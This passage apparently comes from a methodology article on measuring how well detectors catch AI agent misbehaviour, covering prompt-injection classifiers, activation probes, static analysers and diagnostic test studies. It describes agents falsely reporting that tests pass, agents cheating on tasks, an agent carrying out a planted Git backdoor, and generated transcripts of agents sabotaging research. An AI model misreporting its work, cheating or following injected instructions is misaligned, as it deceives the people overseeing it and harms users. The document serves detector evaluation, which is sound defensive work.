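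The agent carried out the attack in 18 of the 25 runs with the instruction. The researchers identified these runs by checking for a file that the benchmark writes when the malicious script runs, and they also inspected the runs. Without this check, they would have counted the other seven runs as misses, although there was nothing to detect. AgentSpy flagged 14 of the 18 attacks and raised no alerts in the 32 runs without an attack.

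All four misses came from the backdoor case, in which the script added a malicious remote, an address where code can be sent, to the settings of the version-control program Git. None of the rules could have matched, because they allow changes inside the workspace, where those settings were stored, and the agent never sent anything to the address. Bühler and colleagues explain that adding a remote is harmful only in some tasks, so detecting it would take a custom rule for the task.

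They summarise the result as a precision of 1.00 and a recall, or detection rate, of 0.78. The precision depends on how many harmless runs they included and how likely these were to trigger the rules. The recall combines four scenarios that AgentSpy caught every time with one that it never caught, so it depends on how often the agent carried out each attack. With the same detector, the rate would have been 14 out of 14 if the agent had refused the backdoor in every run, and 4 out of 9 if it had installed the backdoor five times and carried out each of the other attacks once.

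The security results are therefore demonstrations. AgentSpy can detect one attack from each of four categories, and it does not flag a malicious script that is present but unused. The four detections are more convincing than the key-stealing example because other people wrote the attacks. But Bühler and colleagues also claim that AgentSpy detects four of five categories of attack, and one case per category can't show how it handles other attacks in that category.

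### How to build a demonstration

A demonstration begins with a written description of how the detector is meant to work, precise enough to predict what it will do with a given input. The engineer should specify, for example, that a command counts as a test run only if it starts a listed test program, not if it merely mentions one.

Next, she writes at least one case for each step. EICAR's archives are a good model because they keep the content the same and add one difficulty at a time. She can put the same false claim in an ordinary transcript and then in one so long that the logging system splits it into two files. If only the second case fails, she knows to look at how long, split transcripts are handled. To test delivery, she has to check the queue, since the detector's output can't show whether the flag arrived.

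Each condition in the rule then needs cases that only just meet it and cases that only just don't. For the command condition, one transcript contains a real test run. In another, the agent installs pytest but never runs it, so the word still appears in the log. For the phrase condition, one agent admits that the tests still need to run. Another writes "I can't say whether all tests pass", which contains a listed phrase but makes no false claim, like the negated statements in HateCheck.

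The known blind spots belong in the set too, as expected failures. The engineer records both the correct label and the output expected from the design for each one, even though the two disagree. If the output later changes, she will know that somebody has changed what the detector can detect, perhaps unintentionally.

She can write all of these cases herself, since a demonstration doesn't need independent cases, but a second person should check the labels. Her results might look like this:

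| Transcript | Correct label | Design predicts | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| "All tests pass", no test command | True case | Flag | Flag |
| The same, split across two log files | True case | Flag | Flag |
| "All tests pass", pytest ran and passed | Harmless | No flag | No flag |
| "The tests still need to run", no test command | Harmless | No flag | No flag |
| "All tests pass", pytest installed but never started | True case | Flag | **No flag** |
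| "I can't say whether all tests pass", no test command | Harmless | Flag | Flag |
| "The whole test suite is green", no test command | True case | No flag | No flag |
| "All tests pass", pytest ran one empty test | True case | No flag | No flag |
| "All tests pass", tests passed through an unlisted script | Harmless | Flag | Flag |

The fifth row shows a defect. The rule searches for "pytest" anywhere in a command, so it counts the installation as a test run. Her original 40 transcripts could not have exposed this because none of their logs mentioned pytest. In the last four rows, the detector works as designed but still gives the wrong answer, so correcting those answers would mean changing the design.

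She should publish the table with the version of the rule she tested, and leave out any overall percentage. The rule flagged two of the five true cases, or 40%. Fixing the defect will raise that to three, or 60%, and if she then deletes the two true cases in the rule's blind spots, it will rise to 100%.

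## How far scores fall on cases from other sources

On real transcripts, the engineer's score would fall from 100% to r, the rule's real detection rate, and she can't tell from her fixtures how large that fall would be. Researchers have measured the fall for other detectors by taking one that did well on one set of cases and scoring it again on cases from another source.

None of these studies used fixtures written from the detector's own rules. Most studied a milder problem, in which the test cases resemble the detector's training data. A detector can still fail such a test, so its score carries some information. Others compared invented or unusually clear cases with ordinary ones.

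### Prompt-injection detectors on three benchmarks

Some developers use a small classifier to screen every tool output for prompt injection, since anyone who can put text in an email or web page can plant instructions for the agent that reads it. Liu (2026) tested fifteen such detectors on three benchmarks in *Passing the Test You Trained On*.

The first benchmark, BIPIA, hides attacks in emails, tables and answers to coding questions. The other two, AgentDojo and τ-bench, simulate agents working, for example, at a bank or in a shop's customer service. Both list the correct tool calls for each task. Liu ran these calls without a language model, once on clean data and once with an attack added, and labelled an output as injected if it differed from the clean version. No detector influenced these labels. τ-bench contains no attacks of its own, so Liu took 62 from InjecAgent, the collection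 that also appears in CatchBench, and appended them to product names, which an outside seller might write.

Each detector gives a text a score and flags it if the score is above a threshold. Liu set every threshold so that the detector flagged 1% of the harmless texts in a benchmark, then counted the injections it caught. This favours the detectors a little, because a company would have to choose the threshold before seeing the test data. Five of the fifteen show the pattern:

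| Detector | BIPIA | AgentDojo | τ-bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| PIGuard | 95.1% | 2.1% | 52.7% |
| Sheltron | 57.2% | 20.1% | 95.2% |
| Horizon-Labs | 37.7% | 82.2% | 100.0% |
| Prompt Guard 2 (86M) | 10.4% | 69.4% | 57.9% |
| Prismor | 4.0% | 72.2% | 15.2% |

PIGuard was the best detector on BIPIA and one of the worst on AgentDojo. Its 2.1% on AgentDojo depends on the strict limit on false positives. At its default threshold, PIGuard caught roughly three quarters of the AgentDojo injections, but it also flagged 20% of the harmless outputs. It gave the highest possible score to a message that said only "Password updated." A threshold high enough to allow such messages would also allow almost all the attacks.

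PIGuard's developers published its training data, so Liu could search it for text from the benchmarks. The data contains 1,116 BIPIA inputs, including 65 of the 75 text attacks in the half of BIPIA meant for training. It contains none of the attacks in the test half, and Liu used only those for the 95.1% score. By the usual standard, the developers had kept training and test data apart. But both halves came from the same generator, and BIPIA inserts attacks from both into the same kinds of email and table. Including the training half in the test raised the score only to 97.9%, so PIGuard's success on BIPIA can't come mainly from memorizing particular attacks.

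PIGuard's training data also contains 53 of the 62 InjecAgent attacks, but only as short prompts, never inside a tool output. In τ-bench, all 62 appear inside product names. PIGuard caught 52.1% of the outputs with an attack from its training data and 55.8% of those with one of the other nine. Nine attacks are too few for a precise comparison, but if training on an attack's text had helped much, the first figure should have been clearly higher. Liu concludes that a detector works on inputs whose form resembles its training inputs. Horizon-Labs fits this explanation, since it did best on both agent benchmarks after training on documents and tool outputs with planted instructions. Liu searched five of its training sources and found no text from any of the benchmarks, but the search could find only exact copies. Liu could check only these two detectors because too little was published about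 the others.

Liu used Kendall's rank correlation to test whether detectors keep the same order from one benchmark to another. The correlation is 1 if two rankings put every pair of detectors in the same order, 0 if the rankings are unrelated, and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. For detection, it was 0.01 between BIPIA and AgentDojo and 0.28 between the two agent benchmarks. With fifteen detectors, neither value differs reliably from zero. A team that chose its detector by BIPIA score would have done about as well on AgentDojo by choosing at random.

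False-positive rates were more consistent. Their correlation between the two agent benchmarks was 0.67, which means that about five in six pairs of detectors were in the same order. The rates themselves still differed a lot. ProtectAI v2 flagged 30.1% of the clean outputs in AgentDojo and 66.9% in τ-bench. It flagged only 0.5% of ordinary web pages and 1.2% of emails, so a test on ordinary prose would not have revealed the high rates in the agent benchmarks.

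Both agent benchmarks are simulations with tidy records, and the attacks were not designed to evade any particular detector. Liu therefore treats the detection figures as upper bounds and expects the absolute numbers to change in real use.

### Leaving out a whole dataset

Developers often pool several datasets, train a detector on part of each and test it on the rest. *When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) measured how much this raises the score. Fomin collected about 105,000 prompts from 18 datasets and trained probes on a language model's activations to separate malicious prompts from harmless ones.

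The usual test is five-fold cross-validation. The researcher shuffles all the prompts, divides them into five parts, trains on four and tests on the fifth, and repeats this until each part has served as the test. The probe never sees a test prompt in training, but it does see thousands of others from the same datasets. Leave-one-dataset-out testing removes that advantage:

1. Set one dataset aside completely.
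2. Train a new probe on all the others.
3. Use this probe to score every prompt in the dataset set aside.
4. Put the dataset back and repeat the procedure with the next one.
5. When every dataset has had its turn, pool the scores and calculate the result.

Fomin merged two datasets that used identical system prompts, so there were 17 rounds.

The main result is an AUC (area under the curve). The curve plots the detection rate against the false-positive rate at every threshold. The area under it equals the probability that a randomly chosen malicious prompt gets a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

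With activations from Llama-3.1-8B, the AUC was 0.996 under cross-validation and 0.912 when Fomin left out whole datasets. Among 1,000 random pairs of prompts, the probe would put about 4 in the wrong order in the first test and about 88 in the second. With three other models, the AUC fell by 0.080 to 0.165. Part of the fall may come from pooling scores from 17 separately trained probes, which needn't use the same scale. Fomin found that the best threshold varied widely from round to round.

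The average also hides large differences between datasets. For six of them, Fomin could compare accuracy on the dataset's own official test split with accuracy when the whole dataset was missing from training:

| Dataset | Other prompts from it in training | None in training | Fall (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| jayavibhav | 94.5% | 69.1% | 25.4 |
| mosscap | 99.5% | 79.4% | 20.1 |
| qualifire | 95.8% | 77.8% | 18.0 |
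| enron | 99.2% | 82.6% | 16.6 |
| deepset | 80.2% | 77.7% | 2.5 |
| safeguard | 97.9% | 96.7% | 1.2 |

The two columns don't use exactly the same prompts, so small differences mean little. But a reader couldn't predict from the first column that safeguard would lose one point and mosscap would lose twenty.

Some of the datasets contain only malicious prompts, so accuracy on them is also the detection rate. At a fixed threshold, the Llama probe caught 90.8% of AdvBench and 42.8% of HarmBench, although both are collections of harmful requests. It caught 98.9% of InjecAgent, while the same kind of probe on a smaller model, Qwen-3.5-2B, caught none.

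Fomin suspected that the probes were recognising which dataset a prompt came from. Six datasets are entirely malicious and five are entirely harmless, so a probe can label their prompts correctly from the source alone. For example, one harmless dataset consists of emails from the company Enron, and a probe can label them correctly by recognising Enron emails, without detecting anything about attacks. To test whether the activations contain information about the source, Fomin trained another classifier to identify the dataset from them. It was right 89.1% of the time, and 96.6% of the time when Fomin first converted the activations into a larger set of simpler features.

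This shows that the probes could have used a shortcut, much like the order of the tools in CatchBench, but not that they did. Accuracy also fell on datasets that mix malicious and harmless prompts. When Fomin removed 14 features whose usefulness depended on a particular dataset, the AUC changed by only 0.1 points. Fomin therefore doesn't claim that these shortcuts cause the fall. Seven standard methods for making a classifier less dependent on its sources didn't close the gap either.

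Testing on a left-out dataset isn't the same as testing on real use. Fomin points out that the fall in scores will look too small if the left-out dataset was built the same way as some of the others. If all the datasets differ from what users send, the result could be wrong in either direction.

### Invented and real flaws in software

Engineers who check software for security flaws faced this problem long before there were language models to monitor. They use static analysers, programs that read source code without running it and flag lines that look dangerous. Developers of these tools usually reported how many real flaws the tools found, which doesn't show how many they missed.

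*Testing Static Analysis Tools Using Exploitable Buffer Overflows From Open Source Code* (Zitser, Lippmann and Leek, 2004) tested five tools on 14 known buffer overflows from three widely used internet servers to count how many the tools missed. A buffer overflow occurs when a program writes past the end of the memory reserved for some data, which can let an attacker take over the machine. Most of the tools couldn't process a program as large as the mail server Sendmail, so the researchers made a small program from the code around each flaw, with one version containing the flaw and another in which it was repaired.

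PolySpace caught 87% of the overflows and Splint 57%. The other three tools caught 5% or less. One of them, ARCHER, caught only 1%, although it had earlier achieved a precision of 74% on 2.6 million lines of open-source code, where 160 of its 215 warnings were real violations. The two tools with high detection rates didn't distinguish flawed code from repaired code very well. After the repairs, PolySpace still flagged 63% of the overflows it had caught, and Splint still flagged 70%.

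Zitser and colleagues' experiment shows why scores might fall on real flaws, but it doesn't measure a fall because it had no invented flaws for comparison. They criticise an earlier evaluation for using examples without complicated control flow or flaws that span several functions. In about 43% of their real overflows, one function created the buffer and another overran it.

Goseva-Popstojanova and Perhinschi, in *On the capability of static code analysis to detect security vulnerabilities*, made the direct comparison in 2015. They ran three commercial analysers on Juliet, a suite of short artificial programs from the US National Security Agency, and on three real programs with 44 known flaws. Juliet lies somewhere between an independent test and a rule-derived one. Its creators chose types of flaw partly because existing tools could catch them, and the researchers kept only the types that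 all three analysers were supposed to cover. But nobody wrote the programs from an analyser's rules, and the scores were far from perfect:

| Tool | Juliet, C/C++ | Real C programs | Juliet, Java | Real Java program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 25% | 1 of 12 (8%) | 14% | 7 of 32 (22%) |
| B | 32% | 0 of 12 (0%) | 26% | 3 of 32 (9%) |
| C | 59% | 1 of 12 (8%) | 3% | 5 of 32 (16%) |

In C, every tool did worse on the real programs than on Juliet. Tools A and C each caught one real flaw, and both kept reporting it after the developers had fixed it. In Java, tools A and C did better on the real program than on Juliet.

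The Java result depends on how the Juliet score is calculated. The table counts every artificial program equally, and a few types of flaw account for most of the programs. If every type counts equally, the Java scores on Juliet become 49%, 35% and 36%, and all three tools score lower on the real flaws than on Juliet. The real flaws were also mostly of types not in Juliet, and many spanned several files. The comparison therefore can't separate the effect of artificial code from the effect of a different mix of flaws.

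An analyser can also do worse on artificial code because it is artificial. PVS-Studio's *Why I Dislike Synthetic Tests* gives an example from a public test suite by Toyota ITC. The test sets a pointer (a variable that holds a memory address) to null, meaning no address, and uses it on the next line, which crashes the program. A competing analyser reported the error and PVS-Studio's did not. The company explains that its analyser ignores this pattern in functions whose names contain words such as "crash", "test" or "null", because programmers sometimes write such code on purpose to crash a program during testing. The function in the suite was called "null_pointer_001", so the analyser ignored the error.

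PVS-Studio sells the analyser and was answering a blog post that had rated it about equal to a rival, so it has an interest in discrediting the suite. The example is still sound, because the product's documentation describes the exception and the company shows a real program with deliberate crash code. The example resembles the attack that Net Prowler detected in its real form but not in its synthetic one. PVS-Studio considers another test in the suite absurd, but admits that it is changing the analyser to pass it because people judge analysers by such suites.

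### Clear cases and healthy controls in medicine

Medical researchers have compared far more studies than anyone in software or AI. In many evaluations of a diagnostic test, researchers recruit patients known to have a disease and, separately, people known to be healthy. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* (Pavlou, Kurtz and Song, 2021) explains that the patients in these case-control studies tend to be severely ill, which raises the detection rate. The controls tend to be unusually healthy, which lowers the false-positive rate. This is called spectrum bias. A cohort study avoids it by enrolling everyone who arrives with, say, a certain symptom and finding out afterwards who has the disease.

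Spectrum bias is again a milder problem than rule-derived fixtures, because the patients are real and nobody chose them because the diagnostic test flags them. The engineer would have a problem similar to spectrum bias if she collected only real transcripts with blatant false claims and compared them with transcripts in which the agent never mentioned tests.

To compare results across many tests, researchers need one number that combines detection rate and false-positive rate. They use the diagnostic odds ratio, which divides the odds of a flag among true cases by the odds of a flag among harmless cases:

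Diagnostic odds ratio = (TP/FN) / (FP/TN)

For the month of transcripts in the first section, this ratio is (20/30) / (10/940), or about 63. A test that flags true and harmless cases equally often has a ratio of 1. The relative diagnostic odds ratio is the ratio found in studies with a certain design fault, divided by the ratio found in studies of the same test without that fault. A value above 1 means that the studies with the fault reported better results.

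Lijmer, Mol and colleagues (1999), in *Empirical Evidence of Design-Related Bias in Studies of Diagnostic Tests*, calculated relative diagnostic odds ratios from 184 studies of 218 tests. Case-control studies overestimated performance compared with cohort studies, with a relative diagnostic odds ratio of 3.

Tripling the ratio can raise the detection rate by much less than a factor of 3, or not at all. If a flawed study tripled the engineer's ratio from 63 to 188 and her false-positive rate stayed the same, the odds of detection would rise from 20:30 to 60:30, and the detection rate from 40% to 67%. A true detection rate of 90% would rise only to 96%. If the fault affected only the harmless cases, the detection rate would stay at 40% and the false-positive rate would drop from 1.1% to about 0.35%. Nobody can turn a factor of 3 into a correction for a detection rate without knowing how the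 error divides between true and harmless cases.

A later analysis, *Evidence of bias and variation in diagnostic accuracy studies* (2006), covered 487 studies from 31 meta-analyses. Only one of the studies had no design fault. The analysis found a smaller effect, a relative diagnostic odds ratio of 1.5, for studies that didn't enrol patients consecutively. Consecutive enrolment means taking every eligible patient who comes in during a set period, so researchers can't pass over the difficult ones. Pavlou and colleagues give the example of emergency doctors who use ultrasound to look for blood clots in the leg. The doctors found 70% of the clots in a study with consecutive enrolment, while other studies without it reported 100%, perhaps because they left out patients who were hard to scan or whose results were ambiguous.

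Excluding ambiguous results can also raise a test's score. Pavlou and colleagues describe a meta-analysis of a type of heart scan that doctors sometimes can't read. The AUC was 0.93 when every unreadable scan counted against the test, and between 0.96 and 0.99 when these scans were treated in other ways, such as being left out.

Healthy controls don't always make much difference. In the meta-analysis *Diagnostic performance of Xpert-based assays for spinal tuberculosis*, excluding four studies that had enrolled people not suspected of having the disease didn't materially change the overall result. Including healthy controls can lower only the false-positive rate, and this was still about 1% without them, so there was little room to lower it. The detection rate in the remaining five studies was 80%, with a 95% confidence interval from 59% to 92%, which is too wide to rule out a moderate effect.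 In *Accuracy of Presepsin in Sepsis Diagnosis*, a review of a blood test, the AUC was 0.90 in studies with healthy controls and 0.85 in studies without. The reviewers call these values similar but didn't test the difference.

### When synthetic data carries over

The best evidence that synthetic cases can resemble real ones comes from detectors trained on them. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) built probes that detect conversations in which a language model's answer could do serious harm, for example when a user asks for medical advice. They trained the probes entirely on texts written by GPT-4o, then tested them on six existing datasets, five of which contain natural text, such as medical records and conversations about mental health.

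In the researchers' first attempt, GPT-4o relied on certain words to signal high stakes. To prevent the probes from learning those words, the researchers had the model invent a wide range of situations and then write messages for each one in different tones, lengths and languages. They also removed texts that a simple word-counting classifier could label too easily, which amounts to using a construction-only baseline before training instead of afterwards.

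The probe they chose had a mean AUC above 0.95 on their development datasets, which is impressive because it wasn't trained on text from any of them. But when they limited false positives to 1% on the test datasets, their best probe caught only 43% of the high-stakes conversations, and the best language model they compared it with caught 55%. AUC averages over all thresholds, including many that would give reviewers too many false alarms, so it can be high even when the detection rate is modest at the threshold a company would use.

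The test was also easier than real use. GPT-4o rated the stakes of each text in the datasets from 1 to 10, and the researchers discarded texts rated 4 to 7 and those on which the model wasn't confident. The objection to the readable heart scans also applies to the clear cases that remained. GPT-4o had also written the training texts, so the same model shaped what counted as high stakes in both training and testing, although the researchers checked some of the labels by hand and found them consistent with their own. Adding just 32 examples from a target dataset to the training data noticeably improved performance, so the synthetic texts had not covered everything.

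Scores fall further for other kinds of behaviour. *Coverage, Not Difficulty, Sets How Much Synthetic Data an Activation Probe Needs* (Checkervarty, 2026) compared three targets: high-stakes situations, replies that could injure somebody, and replies that don't follow the user's instructions. Each target includes several kinds of conversation. Failures to follow instructions, for instance, include refusing without reason, contradicting a source the user supplied, and embellishing a text.

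In one experiment, Checkervarty trained a probe on a single kind of conversation and tested it on the other kinds for the same target. The first column gives the typical AUC when language models had written all the conversations, and the second when they came from existing datasets:

| Target | Generated conversations | Existing datasets |
|---|---|---|
| High-stakes situations | 0.98 | 0.87 |
| Harmful replies | 0.86 | 0.75 |
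| Failure to follow instructions | 0.80 | 0.59 |

A probe trained on one kind of high-stakes situation can recognise most other kinds. But a probe trained on one kind of failure to follow instructions does little better than guessing when the conversations come from existing datasets. Refusals and embellishments are both failures of this sort, but they apparently share little that a probe can detect.

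The order of the three targets is the same in both columns, so an experiment on generated conversations alone would have identified the hardest one. But it would have overestimated all three scores, by 0.11 for the first two targets and 0.21 for the third. These figures are rough because two of the targets had only a few hundred conversations from existing datasets, and some of those datasets are themselves partly constructed. High-stakes situations also scored well on four of the datasets that McKenzie and colleagues had used, so the two results aren't fully independent.

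More synthetic data doesn't necessarily help. When Checkervarty gave the generating models only a definition of the target and an example, instruction probes trained on 590 of the resulting conversations reached an AUC of 0.71. The same type of probe reached 0.98 when trained on conversations from the test distributions, so the signal was learnable. Even when the generating models had a detailed description of every kind, the instruction probes needed several times as many examples as the other probes.

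### Why no fixed discount works

The results above show that a tester can't correct a score on artificial or familiar cases by subtracting a standard amount, because a discount that suits one target population will be badly wrong for another. PIGuard's score on BIPIA was 95.1%, which is about 1.8 times its score on τ-bench and 45 times its score on AgentDojo. Sheltron's BIPIA score would have to be cut by almost two thirds to match its AgentDojo score, but raised by two thirds to match its τ-bench score.

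Discounting every score by the same percentage would also leave the detectors in the same order. In Liu's experiment, a team that halved every score would still have picked PIGuard, even though the order on BIPIA had no relation to the order on AgentDojo.

Rule-derived fixtures provide no score to adjust, so choosing a discount amounts to guessing r. If their share of a mixed test set is known, the mixture formula can remove their contribution. The result is the score on the other cases, which may also be unlike real ones.

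A score is more likely to carry over when the test cases have the same log format and surrounding text as the cases the detector will handle in use. The different kinds of true case must also either all appear in the test or share a signal that the detector uses. The high-stakes probes seem to use such a signal. The engineer's rule relies on two phrases and a list of commands, so its results on one kind of false claim can't predict its results on a kind that lacks them.

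## Building an independent test set

To estimate r, the engineer needs test cases and labels that owe nothing to her rule. She can build such a set in eight steps:

1. Define the behaviour without referring to the rule.
2. Define the target population and the unit to count.
3. Choose where the cases come from.
4. Label the cases without seeing the detector's output.
5. Include difficult harmless cases.
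6. Freeze the detector and its threshold.
7. Run the detector once.
8. Retire cases that later help to tune the detector.

The order matters because if she wrote the definition after seeing which transcripts the rule flags, she could settle every doubtful case in the rule's favour without noticing.

### Define the behaviour first

The first section defines a true case as a claim that tests passed when no test that checks the work has passed. This definition doesn't mention phrases or commands, so the engineer's rule can get cases wrong. If she instead defined a true case as a transcript in which the agent says "tests passed" and the log contains no test command, she would only be describing her rule, which could then miss a case only through a bug.

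Adeniji, Shilpika and Papka (2026), in *What the Trace Shows and What the Label Says*, studied a rule narrower than the behaviour a reader would care about. They gave eight language models arithmetic word problems and a calculator, and corrupted each calculator result with a probability of 15%. Corrupted whole numbers were one or two too high or too low, or had two neighbouring digits swapped. Other corrupted numbers were off by 5%. The researchers didn't tell the models that the calculator could be wrong. They recorded both the true and the corrupted results so they could check which one a model used afterwards.

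One of their rules detects verification by checking whether a model sends the calculator an expression that it already sent in an earlier step. In one run, the calculator returned 5 for 2 × 3, but the model used 6 in its next steps. It didn't repeat the calculation or mention the error, and its final answer was correct. The rule recorded no verification, which was correct by its own definition, but anyone using it to measure whether models recover from a faulty tool would have counted this run as a failure.

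Adeniji and colleagues call this quiet replacement, and every model did it. Among the corrupted results whose later use they could determine, the share quietly replaced ranged from 10% for nemotron-3-ultra (101 of 1,006) to 85% for Mistral-Large-3 (201 of 237). These shares are approximate because they come from another rule, which relies partly on searching for phrases that suggest the model noticed the error. Two annotators checked a sample and judged 87% and 75% of that rule's flags correct.

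If the researchers had written test cases from the verification rule, every true case would have contained a repeated calculation and none would have contained a quiet replacement. Leaving out quiet replacements would be a gap if they wanted to measure how often models avoid relying on a wrong result, but not if they only wanted to measure how often models use the calculator twice.

The rule also did badly at recognising verification itself. One of the researchers reviewed 90 runs, and in 81 of them the rule's verification label could be compared with the reviewer's. The two agreed on 67, or 83%. But the reviewer found verification in only 6 of the 81 runs, so a rule that never fired would have agreed on 75. Cohen's kappa corrects for agreement that would arise by chance:

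κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed agreement, and pₑ is the agreement to expect if the two sets of labels were unrelated but kept the same number of positives. The rule found verification in 16 runs and the reviewer in 6, so

pₑ = (16/81 × 6/81) + (65/81 × 75/81) = 0.758

κ = (0.827 − 0.758) / (1 − 0.758) = 0.29

Perfect agreement gives 1, and chance agreement gives 0. Of the 14 disagreements, 12 were false positives that occurred because the rule counts any repeated calculation as a check, even when a model is stuck in a loop.

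Two more annotators, who saw none of the existing labels, then read 40 randomly chosen runs. Their kappas with the rule were 0.28 and −0.18, and their kappa with each other was 0.29. When two careful readers agree so little, a detection rate depends heavily on which of them labelled the runs. The engineer should therefore try out her definition before collecting the test set, by having two people label a few dozen transcripts separately, compare their answers and rewrite the definition until they mostly agree.

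Reading real transcripts is a good idea at this stage, provided they stay out of the test set. Dubois, Zorer and colleagues (2026), in *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems*, searched agent logs for refusals with the keywords "dangerous", "not able" and "sorry". When they read transcripts, they found clear refusals with no obvious keyword. They then defined four categories, including one that no keyword list would have suggested, "indirect refusal", in which an agent avoids the task without saying so.

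The trial will also expose gaps in the definition. Suppose an agent's tests pass, and it then edits the code again and reports success. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026) accepts a claim of verification only if a relevant check was run after the last change to the source code. *AgentSWE* (2026), a benchmark in which coding agents build other agents, found six unsupported reports in its creation tasks, four of them about code that had never been run in its final form. The engineer adds to her definition that a test must pass after the last change to the code.

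### Choose the population and the unit

The engineer wants to know how the rule performs on her company's agents, so she chooses all their transcripts from September 2026. She lists the exclusions in advance, such as sessions that crashed before the agent wrote anything. Exclusions can change a result a lot. In the calculator experiment, nemotron-3-ultra was right in 83.1% of all runs, but in 95.3% of the runs where it answered.

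Next she decides what counts as one case. Counting messages would show exactly which claims the rule misses, but a few long sessions could dominate the result. One source in CatchBench, the benchmark for methods that audit AI agents, includes a server with 622 capabilities, 9.2% of the total in a set of 1,187 configurations. An early version of the scoring program discarded a language model's answers for this server and four smaller configurations because of spelling mismatches. Zhao and colleagues report that the model's detection rate was 74.1% with those answers counted as misses and 83.9% with the five configurations left out.

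Counting transcripts gives each session equal weight and matches the unit a reviewer opens. But a transcript with two false claims counts as caught even if the rule flagged only one.

An incident is one episode of the behaviour, which may span several transcripts. If an agent writes "all tests pass" in a progress file and three later sessions repeat it, that is one incident and four transcripts. Incidents are closest to the harm the company wants to prevent. But someone has to decide which transcripts belong together, and there is no natural count of harmless incidents for calculating a false-positive rate.

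The engineer chooses transcripts, because her rule flags transcripts and her reviewers read them.

### Compare the possible sources

| Source | What it gains | What it distorts | What it can support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logged real cases | Real wording in its real proportions | Little if the draw is random, but true cases may be scarce | A detection rate for the population sampled |
| Incident records | Real cases that mattered to somebody | Leaves out whatever nobody noticed | "The rule flags 9 of our 12 recorded incidents" |
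| Cases by people who have not seen the rules | Variants the rule's author didn't think of | Reflects what the writers imagine, in arbitrary proportions | A demonstration on a wider range of cases |
| Cases from a different model and brief | Many detailed cases at low cost | Repeats the model's habits | A demonstration on that model's cases |
| Planted faults | Known labels in real surroundings | May leave traces of the insertion | How detection varies with the kind of fault, if the insertion leaves no usable trace |

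Only the first source lets the engineer estimate r without further assumptions, but she may have to read a lot to find enough true cases. Mohl, Gardner-Challis and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks*, built scanners that use a language model to search agents' transcripts for flaws in the benchmark itself, such as a leaked answer. They wanted about 100 confirmed true cases to estimate a scanner's detection rate, which would have meant reading about 1,000 transcripts at a prevalence of 10%.

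A sample may also contain no examples of the behaviour. In *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026), Claude Code and Codex CLI ran the test suite before their final message in all 288 steps where the author could read their commands. A sample of those steps would include no cases of an agent skipping the tests, so it could not be used to measure how well a rule detects them.

Incident records supply true cases without extensive reading, but the engineer has to check how each incident was found. If reviewers found most of them in the rule's own queue, the rule will score well on them because it had already flagged them. Incidents that a customer or a later crash exposed are better, although they over-represent false claims with visible consequences.

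Colleagues who write cases should receive the definition and a description of the agents' work, but not the rule or the fixtures. The engineer should choose more than one person who has dealt with false claims before, because each will have favourite phrases.

A language model that writes test cases needs the same restricted brief, and it should not be the model that helped write the rule. *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) used 500 generated transcripts of agents doing serious harm, such as sabotaging research. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the transcripts, Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether they looked realistic, and the pipeline revised each one until it passed. The revisions added convincing details such as tool errors and recoveries. But this process can remove only what the judging model recognises as unrealistic, and a detector's results on such egregious acts are weak evidence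 of how it would handle milder ones.

Generated data can also contain regularities that no reader would notice. Gates (2008), in *A Case Study in Testing a Network Security Algorithm*, describes one in a widely used set of simulated network traffic from 1998. One kind of packet always carried four bytes of options, while in real traffic the number ranged from 0 to 28.

To avoid this, Gates planted attacks in real traffic. Her detector looks for co-ordinated scans, in which an attacker uses several computers to search a network for openings. She identified seven variables that might affect detection, such as the number of computers and the share of the network they covered. She then ran 116 scans on an isolated test network, 96 with combinations of extreme values and 20 with random combinations. She inserted the recordings into scan data from eight real networks.

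The detector found some scans perfectly and missed others entirely, and Gates fitted a model that predicts the probability of detection from a scan's characteristics. Planted faults are well suited to showing how detection depends on such characteristics. An average detection rate over the 116 scans would mean much less, because she chose mostly extreme combinations of characteristics. She also had to assume that the real traffic contained no co-ordinated scans of its own, because any that the detector found would have been counted as false positives.

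The engineer can use several sources as long as she reports the results for each one separately. *RH-Detect* (2026) includes 167 cheating and 167 honest transcripts from MALT, a collection of agent runs in which some agents misbehaved unprompted and others were instructed to. If most of the cheating transcripts came from instructed agents, a good overall score might not hold for agents that cheated unprompted.

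### CatchBench's five tests for planted faults

Planted faults are appealing because their surroundings are real and their labels are certain. Zhao and colleagues planted some in CatchBench and then set five tests that planted faults must pass before results on them count as evidence.

They applied the tests to two sets. The file-level set starts from 188 successful runs of coding agents. The researchers inferred the dependencies between steps by assuming that each step that uses a file depends on the last step that used it. They then planted one fault per run by editing these dependencies. In 82 runs, they redirected a dependency to an older step, as if the agent had relied on an outdated version of the file. In the other 106, they deleted a dependency, as if the agent had acted without information it needed.

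The successor set uses customer-service runs from τ-bench. The researchers changed a value in one of the agent's tool calls and derived the dependencies again from the altered record, instead of editing a dependency directly as they had before.

| Test | File-level set | Successor |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The fault matches a documented kind of failure | Pass | Undetermined |
| 2. No construction-only baseline finds it trivially | **Fail** | Undetermined |
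| 3. Altered and clean runs have similar overall statistics | Undetermined | Undetermined |
| 4. The labels don't depend on a detector | Pass | Pass |
| 5. People confirm that the fault is real | Not met | Not met |

The first test excludes arbitrary damage that no real agent would cause. The file-level set passes because outdated and missing information are both known failures. In the successor, the researchers found only 16 suitable places for an outdated value, in 6 of 660 runs, and no natural example to compare them with. They had also adjusted their method while looking at the same data, so they did not reach a verdict.

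The file-level set fails the second test because of how the researchers built the clean runs. In a clean run, every step that uses a file points to the previous step that used it. Both kinds of planted fault break this pattern. A baseline that checks only whether the pattern holds found all 82 redirected and all 106 deleted dependencies, and flagged none of the 188 clean runs. A detector could get a perfect score the same way without recognising that information is outdated or missing.

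For the successor, Zhao and colleagues wrote six baselines that look for traces of editing, such as a value in an unusual format or position. All six scored close to chance on the deleted-information fault, but this is reassuring only if the baselines work. By planting an obvious trace, the researchers have shown that three of the six respond. The other three, including the one that scored furthest above chance, might have missed any traces the edits left.

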